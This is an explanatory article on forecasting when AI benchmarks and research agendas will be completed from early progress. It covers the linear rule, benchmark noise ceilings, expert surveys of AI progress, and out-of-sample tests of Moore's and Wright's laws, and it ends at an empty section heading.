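# Forecasting when AI benchmarks and safety research agendas will be completed from early progress

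## What does it take to turn early progress into a finishing date?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI models. A research agenda is a stated set of problems that its backers hope to solve to reach a particular goal, such as making advanced AI systems reliably safe. People want to know early when either will be finished, but often the only hard information they have is how much has been done so far.

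Suppose that two years after a benchmark's release, the best model scores 5% on it. To turn that score into a finishing date, a forecaster has to choose a measure of progress (here, the percentage of tasks solved), a finish line (the level that counts as done), and a shape for the path from the current score to the finish line. The 5% is the completion fraction, the share of the target that models have reached so far.

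### One score, three dates

The simplest shape is a straight line. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the letters stand for human-level AI) sets out the calculation and credits the idea to the economist Robin Hanson. Divide the years spent by the fraction of progress made, and the result is the total time; then subtract the years already gone. This is the linear rule. For the benchmark at 5%:

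2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 years in total, so 38 more years.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the rule assumes progress will continue at its average rate so far. The rule also needs an end point. A short wiki entry, *Fractional progress argument for AI timelines*, describes the argument as a trend combined with "some cutoff level".

Now suppose that the score doubles every year. It goes from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and hits 100% early in the fifth year:

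ln(100 ÷ 5) ÷ ln 2 = 4.3 years.

Doubling has to stop at 100%, and it would be odd for progress to run at full speed into the ceiling. An S-curve slows down first. The standard example is the logistic curve, which is easiest to handle in log-odds: for a score p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 5% has log-odds of −2.94 and a score of 95% has +2.94. On this scale a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling is a straight line. While p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the log-odds rise almost exactly as the logarithm of the score does, and the curve starts out looking like plain doubling. Give it the same early growth rate, ln 2 or 0.693 per year, and the time from 5% to 95% is

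(2.94 + 2.94) ÷ 0.693 = 8.5 years.

The finish line matters more under some shapes than others. These are the years still to go:

| Finish line | Straight line | Doubling every year | Logistic, same early growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 34 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| 95% | 36 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 37.6 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| 100% | 38 | 4.3 | never |

The first two years of scores barely help a forecaster decide which column to use. All three curves pass through about 2.5% one year after release. At release, the straight line is at zero and the other two are at about 1.3%, a difference of four correct answers on a 300-question benchmark. The sampling error of a 5% score on that benchmark is about as large, at 1.3 percentage points. A year from now, the straight line will be at 7.5% and the other two at 10% and 9.5%, so a forecaster could start to doubt the straight line but would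 still have no real grounds for choosing between the other two.

All three forecasts apply the linear rule, but on different scales, which is why their dates differ so much. Measured in percentage points, the benchmark is 5% complete. Measured in doublings, it has covered two of the 6.3 that separate 1.25% from 100%, so it is 32% complete. Dividing two years by 0.32 gives a total of about 6.3 years, which leaves the same 4.3 years to go. In log-odds, with 95% as the finish line, it is 19% complete. A completion fraction therefore means little unless its scale is stated, and choosing a scale means assuming a shape for the progress curve.

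### What counts as finished

FrontierMath, for example, is a benchmark of original problems written by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model can reason and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Its score is the share of problems it solves, with no partial credit.

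Forecasts usually concern the frontier score, the best score any model has reached by a given date. It rises in steps as companies release models, and it cannot fall while the question set stays the same. The steps are coarser on a small benchmark. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 43 problems. If models had solved two of them after two years, the linear rule would give 41 more years. With three solved, it would give 27, so one lucky solution would bring the date forward by 14 years.

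Many benchmarks need a finish line below 100%, because some of their questions or answer keys are wrong. The highest score that a correct solver could get is called the noise ceiling. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper about how models explain their reasoning, cites an error rate of about 6.7% in the answer key of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A solver who got every MMLU question right would therefore score around 93%, and a model could reach 95% only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

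On harder benchmarks the problem is worse, since fewer people can check the answers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields. They passed 668 as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. The defects they counted include errors in notation and explanation that need not change the right answer, so a pass rate of 27% does not imply that the original test had a noise ceiling of 27%. Still, the repairs alone raised the scores of the eight models they tested by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

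FrontierMath had similar trouble, and people were already quoting scores on it before its noise ceiling was known. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If correct solvers lose the point on problems with fatal errors, the ceiling was then near two-thirds, and no forecast of when models would reach 90% could have been correct. The June revision addressed errors in 42% of problems and, according to Epoch AI, removed twelve problems, seven of them from Tier 4. That cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the fraction solved could change even if no model solved a new problem.

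The ceiling also affects the forecast for scores well below the top. Suppose the logistic curve in the example has the same start and early growth but levels off at 80% instead of 100%. It then takes 7.8 years to reach 75%, instead of 5.8. Two years into the forecast, the curve would be at 16.8% instead of 17.4%. That difference is too small to notice, which is one reason S-curves fitted to early data so often miss.

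Human-level performance is a popular alternative finish line, but it is hard to define. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. On FrontierMath, one number theorist working for a weekend would set a very different baseline from a team of specialists working for a month. Models may also pass the human score and keep improving, in which case the benchmark can still measure progress.

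Akhtar and colleagues study a different end point, saturation, which a benchmark reaches when the top models score so close to one another and to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes them. If the top models cluster well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. To measure the clustering, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. They use this ratio, R, to compute an index, exp(−R²), that runs from 0 (well separated) to 1 (indistinguishable).

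The date at which a benchmark saturates by this test depends a good deal on how the standard error is calculated. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89% on 300 questions. With the ordinary standard error, the index is 0.21, which counts as low saturation in the study. By default, however, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. This raises the index to 0.91, or very high. The ranking of their 60 benchmarks hardly changed between the two settings, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, so the index is good enough for ranking benchmarks but not for dating when one crosses a threshold. The study also uses the best score so far as its stand-in for the ceiling, which is sensible near the end of a benchmark's life but useless to a forecaster working from the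 first 5% of progress.

A flat 90% threshold avoids some of this. It is arbitrary, but everyone can agree on whether models have reached it, provided the noise ceiling is above 90%.

### Research agendas and the growing list

A benchmark has a fixed list of questions before anyone starts, but a research agenda has no such list, or has one that its authors expect to revise. Suppose an agenda lists 20 problems and researchers solve three in the first two years. The completion fraction is 15%, so the linear rule gives 2 ÷ 0.15 = 13.3 years in total, or a little over 11 more years.

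But solving problems tends to turn up others. If the first three solutions reveal ten sub-problems that nobody had listed, the fraction solved falls to 3 out of 30, and the forecast rises to 18 more years even though the team has worked as fast as before. Suppose instead that new problems keep appearing at a steady rate. The team solves 1.5 problems a year, so if one new problem appears each year, the original backlog of 17 shrinks by only half a problem a year and takes 34 years to clear, and if 1.5 appear each year, the programme never finishes.

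The denominator can also shrink, because one result may settle several problems at once or show that a listed problem did not matter. The problems are also unlikely to be equally hard. Researchers may well start with those they know how to attack, in which case the early rate would overstate later progress. AI Impacts faces a similar difficulty when it extrapolates progress in the subfields of AI. It notes that some subfields important to general AI may not exist yet, and nobody can report a completion fraction for those.

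Unlike with a benchmark, deciding when a research agenda is complete is a matter of judgement. Researchers could solve every listed problem without achieving the named goal, or achieve the goal without solving every problem.

### Testing a method on data it has not seen

Early data seldom reveal the right shape of curve, and trying several curves and keeping the one that best fits the past has a poor record. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, retells a story of Milton Friedman's from 1945. Friedman, an economist, fitted a statistical model to data on turbine-blade alloys to predict how long each would last from its composition, the stress and the temperature. The model fitted the existing data very well. He used it to design two new alloys that it predicted would last several hundred hours at high temperature, but both broke in under four hours in the laboratory.

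Armstrong cites a study in which Pant and Starbuck compared 13 forecasting methods on 1,001 data series. They ranked the methods by how well they fitted past data and by how accurately they forecast later data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49 for forecasts one period ahead and only 0.2 for forecasts six periods ahead. With a different measure of error, the correlations were slightly negative. A good fit is therefore some evidence that a forecast will be accurate, but weaker evidence for long-range forecasts, such as when a benchmark now at 5% will be completed.

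The better check is an out-of-sample test, which judges a method on data that wasn't used to fit it. Hindcasting does this with historical data. The tester picks a past date, fits the method only to data from before it, and compares the forecast with what followed, then repeats the process with later dates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies: "We put ourselves in the past, pretend we don't know the future". In most of their tests, they used only six yearly data points and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which is reasonably similar to predicting when a distant target will be reached from a short record.

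Hindcasts can reveal that a method forecasts poorly even though it fits past data well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar exercise on 62 technologies, which started with six formulas. One of them, from the economist William Nordhaus, explained falling costs by both the passage of time and the amount produced. It fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit chance variation in the past data.

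Hindcasting has its own weaknesses. Forecasts from neighbouring start dates share most of their data, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand separate cases. The tester also knows how history turned out and may unintentionally pick methods that fit it. This second problem seems minor for mechanical methods, since Armstrong reports that the findings were similar when organisers reran a large forecasting competition in real time, before the outcomes existed. It is more serious for human judgement, because experts cannot easily forget what they know.

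### Errors in level and errors in date

Most such tests ask how far a forecast was from the level reached by a given date. Someone who wants a finishing date needs the reverse, the date at which a given level is reached, and a method can do well on the first and badly on the second. Roughly,

error in date = error in level ÷ speed of progress at that point.

In the logistic example, the score rises by about 17 points a year as it passes 50%, so a two-point error in the forecast score makes the date wrong by six weeks. At 95% the score rises by only 3.3 points a year, and the same error makes the date wrong by about seven months. Near 99% it rises by 0.7 points a year, and the date is wrong by nearly three years.

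The more slowly a technology improves, the more an error in its forecast cost shifts the forecast date for reaching a target. Farmer and Lafond equate a factor of two in the cost of solar modules, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, with about 7.5 years of progress. For a technology that improves by 2% a year, the same factor corresponds to about 35 years.

The solar forecast by Nagy and colleagues, made from data up to 2009, is quite informative about cost but leaves the date when solar matches coal open by more than a decade. They expected solar electricity for homes to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11. Coal power cost about 5 cents. The central forecast reaches that level around 2022. At the low end of the range, solar reaches it before 2020, and at the high end it still costs about twice as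 much as coal in 2030. These ranges show the typical size of error, so actual costs could fall outside them.

For this reason it makes sense to give a probability for each year instead of a single date. Farmer and Lafond work through a case in which solar modules start at three times the price of a rival whose cost is flat on average. The chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% after about 11 years. Making the rival's price more volatile doesn't move that midpoint, but it spreads the probability over more years on either side. Benchmarks are simpler because a frontier score on a fixed set of questions never falls, while prices can cross and cross back. The chance that the score is at least 90% in a given year is therefore also the chance that models will have reached 90% by that year.

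## What happened when researchers were asked how far AI had come?

AI as a whole has no test score to put into the linear rule, so Robin Hanson, the economist behind the rule, asked experts to estimate the completion fraction instead. Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference on his old specialty, the use of probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he recounts guessing that the area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He concluded that if their answer was typical, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

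Until 2017 Hanson kept putting the question to experts he met, about 15 in all. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers. Here are most of them, with the date that the linear rule gives for each:

| Subfield | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Human level by the linear rule |
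|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | – |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | after 3994 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 2195 |
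| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | after 5997 |

When AI Impacts ran the calculation on Hanson's survey, the median was 372 years from 2020. A single answer of 5% given in 2012 produces the same figure. Dividing 20 years by 0.05 gives 400 years in total, and subtracting the 20 years already past and the 8 years between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372.

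### A bigger survey and a much earlier date

A larger group of researchers answered a similar question in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 machine learning researchers took part, 21% of those contacted. Each received a random subset of the questions, and 111 answered this one. They named the research area they had worked in longest and for how many years. Then they estimated how far the area had come since they joined it, as a percentage of the distance from that starting point to software with "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". They also said which half of their time in the area had seen faster progress, and 67% chose the second half.

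AI Impacts left out answers of 100% or more, which leave nothing to extrapolate, and applied the linear rule to the other 107:

| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Every row uses the same arithmetic, so the tenfold gap between the first two must come from the answers. Much of it seems to come from the length of the period people were judging. Hanson's experts all judged twenty years, while most of the 2016 respondents judged less than ten. If a researcher with 20 years in an area says it has come 12% of the way, the rule puts human level 143 years after 2020, almost exactly the median for that group. If a researcher with five years in the area gives the same answer, the rule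 puts human level 33 years after 2020, close to the median for the whole survey. If people tend to answer "about a tenth" whatever the period, the rule will give newcomers earlier dates than veterans even when they have the same impression of the field.

Acceleration also explains some of the gap, since a twenty-year average mixes fast recent years with slow early ones. But a subfield's last twenty years of progress include its last five, so unless it went backwards at some point, its twenty-year average is at least a quarter of its five-year average. So for the same subfield, using the twenty-year average instead of the five-year one can make the estimated time remaining at most four times as long. Counted from 2016, the veterans' median was 146 years and the under-ten group's was 28, a ratio of 5.2. If five years was typical of the under-ten group, acceleration alone can't explain a ratio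 that large, though with only eight veterans, working in different subfields, the excess could be chance.

Nine of Hanson's experts commented on the pace of progress. Three called it steady, two said it was slowing and four said it was speeding up. Those four all answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said the acceleration had happened in the previous five years. A change that recent would have little effect on an average over twenty years.

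The two surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts notes that nobody in the 2016 survey named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, and that a survey of machine learning researchers could miss other subfields that matter. Hanson didn't select his sample systematically. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, described it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Hanson asked them in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, wondered whether he somehow inspired agreement in his audience.

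Two experts on the same subject may not mean the same thing by a percentage. Constraint satisfaction is the problem of finding values that meet a list of conditions, as in timetabling. Faltings said that computers had already passed human level at it twenty years earlier, and Kautz said that they had been at human level then and had since passed it. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said that her field had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. They may well have agreed about what the software could do but been measuring progress toward different goals. On language, Kautz's figure was half the one Cardie had given three years earlier, although the field had not gone backwards in between. Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, which is informative but isn't a percentage.

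Respondents also had to choose a scale. Grace suggested that some might picture steady exponential growth and not think of it as acceleration. They could answer "5%, no acceleration" while expecting the remaining 95% to go quickly, but the linear rule would turn that answer into a forecast of nearly four more centuries.

### The computing objection

Computing power grew exponentially over the twenty years that Hanson's experts were judging, so extending their rate of progress arguably means extending that growth as well. The 2016 questionnaire stated that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years. If that continued for 372 years, the same money would buy

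20^37.2 ≈ 10^48

times as much computing, and economic growth would add several more zeros. This is vastly more computing than evolution could have used to produce human intelligence, and more than physics seems to allow. The objection concludes that nobody should believe human-level AI needs so much. If 5% was a fair impression of the progress made by 2012, then the remaining 95% must need far less than nineteen times the growth in resources that the first 5% did.

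This is a strong argument against 372 years, but a weaker one against the 36 years from the full 2016 survey, over which the same trend would make computing only about 50,000 times cheaper. It also implies an earlier date only if far less computing is enough. If steady progress instead requires exponential growth in computing, and that growth has to stop, progress will slow and human-level AI will arrive even later than Hanson's date. Evolution is some evidence that far less computing is enough, but it doesn't show that researchers will find the right algorithms.

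The 2016 survey offers a rough check on whether researchers thought progress depended on computing. AI Impacts asked them how much less progress they would have expected over the past decade if one input had been smaller. The median answer was 50% less if hardware costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, which is about half the fall on a logarithmic scale. This is consistent with the objection's assumption that progress tracks the number of times computing power has doubled. But the median was also 50% less if algorithms had improved half as much, so respondents didn't think only hardware mattered.

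The median respondent expected 30% less progress with half as many researchers. By the same ratio, doubling the number of researchers would raise progress by about 43%, so a growing field should speed up unless its problems get harder, which is another reason to doubt a constant rate. However, these answers are not very reliable. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that when they asked such questions again in 2023, so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood.

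Hanson defended his method in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He trusts people who have worked on hard problems for a long time, because they have seen how many kinds of task there are and how many obstacles remain. He thinks newcomers who see an impressive result are more likely to conclude that the rest must be close. He also thinks people reason better about their own subfield than about AI in general, because they remember everything that still doesn't work on problems they have studied for twenty years, but rely on simple, abstract theories when asked when human-level AI will arrive.

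He wasn't much moved by the recent successes, either. Every AI boom since the middle of the twentieth century has had demonstrations that amazed people. He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a jump, but considered it no more unusual than other jumps in computing over the previous 70 years. On this view, a burst of progress in one subfield is normal and is little evidence about the rest. But he considered past rates a guide only while the field remains in a "similar regime", with the same sorts of problems, tools, people and incentives. The computing objection is in effect that no regime based on exponential growth can last for centuries.

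In a later comment in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, made while GPT-3 was still in the news, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 and said he was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years". By then he was arguing from a different measure, the share of the world's pay that goes to AI, which he described as very low and rising very slowly.

### Asking for a date instead

The 2016 survey also included a direct question about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this within 40 years, or by 2056, the same year AI Impacts got from the completion fractions.

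The extrapolation's match with one of the direct answers looks less impressive because those answers varied so widely. When AI Impacts instead asked for the probability that machines would be able to do every task within 40 years, the median was 30%. When it first asked people about several specific occupations and then asked when machines would be able to do all occupations, the median was 90 years. Doing every task and doing every occupation are nearly the same, so much of this difference probably comes from the wording.

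AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. It combined the direct answers by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The resulting 50% date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 2047 in the 2023 survey. A later analysis by Grace and colleagues put the 2022 date at 2060. The 50% date for every occupation was in the late 2130s in the 2016 survey, 2164 in the 2022 survey, and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

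In the 2023 survey, the completion fractions gave a median of 19 years to human level in the respondent's own area, compared with 24 years for every task when respondents were asked directly. The 19-year figure may be too high, because the formula that Grace and colleagues print, time worked divided by fraction covered, gives the total time from when the researcher joined the area until AI reaches human level. If they didn't subtract the years already worked, the remaining time is overstated by those years, or five years for someone with the median experience.

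Taken at face value, the 19 years imply that the extrapolated date moved from 2056 to 2042 between 2016 and 2023. The direct forecast also moved 14 years earlier. If the subfields had been advancing at a constant rate, the extrapolated date would have stayed the same. The surveys reached different people, so some of the shift could reflect who answered, but it is what one would expect if progress was speeding up. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

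In the 2023 survey, time in the field had no significant effect on when respondents expected machines to do every task, but in the 2016 extrapolations, veterans' dates were more than a century later than newcomers'. This suggests that veterans don't generally expect AI to take much longer than newcomers do, and that their late dates come mostly from dividing a longer career by a similar fraction. Hanson could reply that asking directly for a date gets abstract, unreliable answers from veterans too.

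None of this shows whether either method is accurate. The same people answered both kinds of question and may have relied on the same general sense of how fast AI was progressing. Grace and colleagues point out that no particular share of research areas has to reach human level before AI can do everything. A fourth round took place in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts described the results as "coming soon".

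### Hanson's subfields in late 2026

The linear rule also implies how far each subfield should have come by now, which we can check, unlike a forecast for 2392. For language, Cardie's answer works out at one percentage point a year, or about 33% of the way to human level by 2026. Kautz's works out at half a point a year, or 15%. AI models now translate between major languages, summarise long documents and answer questions about them, about as well as an educated person on most such tasks. They still make mistakes that people wouldn't, so whether they have fully reached human level is debatable, but neither 15% nor 33% is believable, so the constant rate has clearly failed for language.

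It has probably failed for analogical reasoning as well. Mitchell's 5% implies that the field should now be less than 9% of the way there. Much of her early work concerned letter-string puzzles, such as what ijk should become if abc becomes abd. General-purpose language models can solve most of these puzzles, though solving them is only a small part of what people do with analogies.

The models behind the burst of progress in language also write software, solve mathematical problems and interpret images, which makes it harder for Hanson to call that progress one of his normal bursts within a single subfield. In 2015 Grace listed one possible reason why fractions and dates disagreed, which was that researchers might expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce the full range of human skills. AI Impacts' calculation instead assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches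 human level, which makes little sense if progress in one subfield can also advance the others.

Robotic grasping is harder to judge. Dollar's answer of under 1% in twenty years implies, at a steady rate, less than 0.6 percentage points of progress between 2014 and 2026. Warehouse robots now pick up many objects they have never handled before, which looks like more progress than that, and Dollar himself had noticed progress speeding up. But a person can also button a shirt or find a key in a full pocket. Without an agreed list of such tasks, nobody can say whether grasping is now 5% or 50% of the way to human level.

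For some of the other subfields, it isn't clear what to measure. Work on knowledge representation in the 1990s largely meant writing facts in formal languages that a program could reason with. Language models can use a great deal of knowledge without most of those formal methods, so one could say either that the problem is nearly solved or that the field's own approach has hardly advanced. Timothy Meese, who told Hanson that early vision had come 5% of the way, studies human vision and may have meant scientists' understanding of it.

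Husfeldt's subfield, explanations that people can understand, has the same ambiguity. Models can now give a fluent explanation of almost any answer, so the field has come a very long way since 2017 if explanations only need to be understandable. But they may not match how the model actually reached its answer. In the 2023 survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for its choices by 2028.

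## How well do Moore's law and Wright's law forecast technologies out of sample?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI against the outcome, but companies and governments have decades of cost records for transistors, aluminium and solar panels. Most hindcasts on such records have tested two trends, Moore's law and Wright's law. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. (Gordon Moore originally observed a trend in the number of transistors on a chip.) Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from a study of aircraft manufacture, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles.

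### Why the two laws usually agree

As formulas, the laws are

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost = C × x^(−w)

where t is time in years, x is cumulative production, and B, C, a and w are positive constants that differ between technologies. The constant a is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. While it is small, it is close to the percentage fall, so a = 0.10 means that cost drops by 9.5% a year. The constant w sets the fall per doubling, because doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put w at 0.38 for solar modules, which works out at a 23% fall per doubling.

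If making more solar panels lowers their cost, as Wright's law assumes, a government can bring the cost down sooner by subsidising production. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on the date, so a subsidy would not speed up the decline.

They can still give the same forecast. Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that if cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A × e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes

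cost = C × A^(−w) × e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with a = wg. In the solar data of Lafond and colleagues, the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Multiplying by 0.38 gives 0.121, and the logarithm of cost did fall by 0.121 a year. Nagy and colleagues found the same agreement across their whole collection of technologies, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

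The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. At solar's growth rate, cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years. If factories kept making panels at today's rate, the next doubling would take about 3 years, the one after it 6, and the third nearly 13. Wright's law would then forecast a long slowdown in the fall of costs, while Moore's law would forecast that costs keep falling at the same rate.

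### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected every series they could find with at least ten years of both cost and production data and no missing years. The longest covered 39 years. Their six formulas included Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year lag. A fourth, from Goddard, made cost depend on the current year's output, as it would if large factories rather than experience lowered costs. A fifth combined annual and cumulative production. The sixth was the Nordhaus formula, which they later dropped.

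That formula contains Moore's law and Wright's law as special cases, so it must fit any past series at least as well as either. Sahal's result helps explain why it failed on later data. When production grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative production is almost a straight line in time, so the data can't separate the effects of time and production on cost. The best fit may attribute a steep fall in cost to time and a nearly offsetting rise to production. These errors cancel in the past data but distort the forecast when production growth changes.

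Among the remaining formulas, Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons. The formula combining annual and cumulative production did worse at long horizons, and Moore's law did too, to a lesser extent. The advantage of Wright's law over Moore's was borderline statistically significant.

Nagy and colleagues measured forecast error by taking the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, ignoring its sign, and then taking the square root, because the result rises in a straight line with the forecast horizon. This measure started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the formula, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. They describe the rise as about 2.5% a year, but this does not mean 2.5% of the cost. With base-10 logarithms, a typical forecast would be wrong by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5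 after ten years and by a factor of 3 after twenty.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, aluminium and refined cane sugar were among the easiest to forecast. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's progress has been than from choosing the right formula.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. They began by changing how Moore's law treats bad luck. Suppose a shortage of raw materials pushes this year's cost above its trend. A trend line fitted to the whole record implies that the cost will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which each shock has a permanent effect:

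y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change in y (negative when cost is falling), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast starts from the latest cost and projects forward the average yearly change from the last m years. On average, this version's forecasts were more accurate than the trend line's, especially over short horizons.

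Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made each forecast from a run of six yearly costs, which gives five yearly changes (m = 5). Forecasting every later year from every such run produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them no more than 20 years ahead. Long series dominate the full set. A ten-year series gives ten forecasts, while the 79 years of data on American milk give 2,701, a third of the 8,212. They found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the broad results.

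If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast T years ahead is

K² × (T + T²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks. Good and bad shocks partly cancel, so their combined squared effect grows in proportion to T. The second term comes from error in the estimated rate of progress. Estimating that rate by averaging m yearly changes gives a squared error of K²/m. The same error is added in each of the T years forecast, which multiplies the squared error by T². The two terms are equal when T = m, that is, when the forecast covers as many years as the data. With m = 5 and T = 20, the second term is four times the first.

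The forecaster also has to estimate K, and five changes may by chance vary much less than the technology's changes usually do. With m = 5, the need to estimate K alone doubles the expected squared error when the error is measured in units of the estimated K.

The real errors grew with the horizon much as this theory implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large at every horizon. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, a tendency for good years to follow good years and bad to follow bad. Shocks that come in runs cancel less. They also make a short record more misleading, because all five years may belong to the same run. To allow for this, the corrected model adds a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each new one, and over long windows and horizons it multiplies the squared error by

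(1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²).

Setting θ = 0.63 multiplies the expected squared error by 1.9, which matches the observed errors well. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to produce the match, so the overall size of the errors is not independent evidence for their model. A single value also worked across 20 horizons, which is more impressive. But the individual series point to an average θ of only about 0.25, which would raise the squared error by about half, and the statistical tests rejected that value. Some of the error beyond what θ = 0.25 predicts may well come from slow changes in the rate of progress, which the model assumes is constant for each technology.

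Lengthening the window from four yearly changes to sixteen reduced the errors about as much as expected if the rate of progress were constant, so old data were still useful. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. On average, the noise K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so rapid progress doesn't make the trend more reliable.

### From an error in cost to an error in date

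Take a technology with a = 0.10 and K = 0.10. These are ordinary values, and titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, has both. Its cost should halve in

ln 2 ÷ 0.10 = 6.9 years.

With five yearly changes to work from, the standard deviation of the forecast at that point is

0.10 × √(6.9 + 6.9²/5) = 0.41

in the logarithm of cost. Since the logarithm falls by 0.10 a year, this corresponds to an error of about 4 years in the date. With 20 yearly changes, the error is about 3 years. The same calculation for more distant targets, and for someone with only two years of data, gives

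| Target | Expected wait | Error with 2 years of data | Error with 5 | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cost | 7 years | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| A tenth of the cost | 23 years | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| A twentieth of the cost | 30 years | 22 | 14 | 9 |

These errors are one standard deviation, so about a third of outcomes would fall outside them. They are also too small, because they treat K as known and the shocks as independent. If the shocks are correlated, with θ = 0.63, the errors for halving rise from 4 years to 5 and from 3 years to 4.

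The true range of halving times is also lopsided. With five yearly changes, the estimated rate of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.045. At the estimated rate, the cost halves in about 7 years. If the real rate is 0.145, halving takes 4.8 years, about two years less, but if it is 0.055, halving takes 12.5 years, more than five years longer. A forecast of "7 years, give or take 4" therefore understates how late the date could be.

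Farmer and Lafond projected from the trend that the cost of solar modules would fall from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical 2023 cost of $0.26 in 2020 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, the cost reached that level two or three years earlier than the trend predicted. The forecast was good, but it would have been hard to get wrong because its one-standard-deviation range was wide, from roughly $0.15 to $0.62.

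### Wright's law with production known in advance

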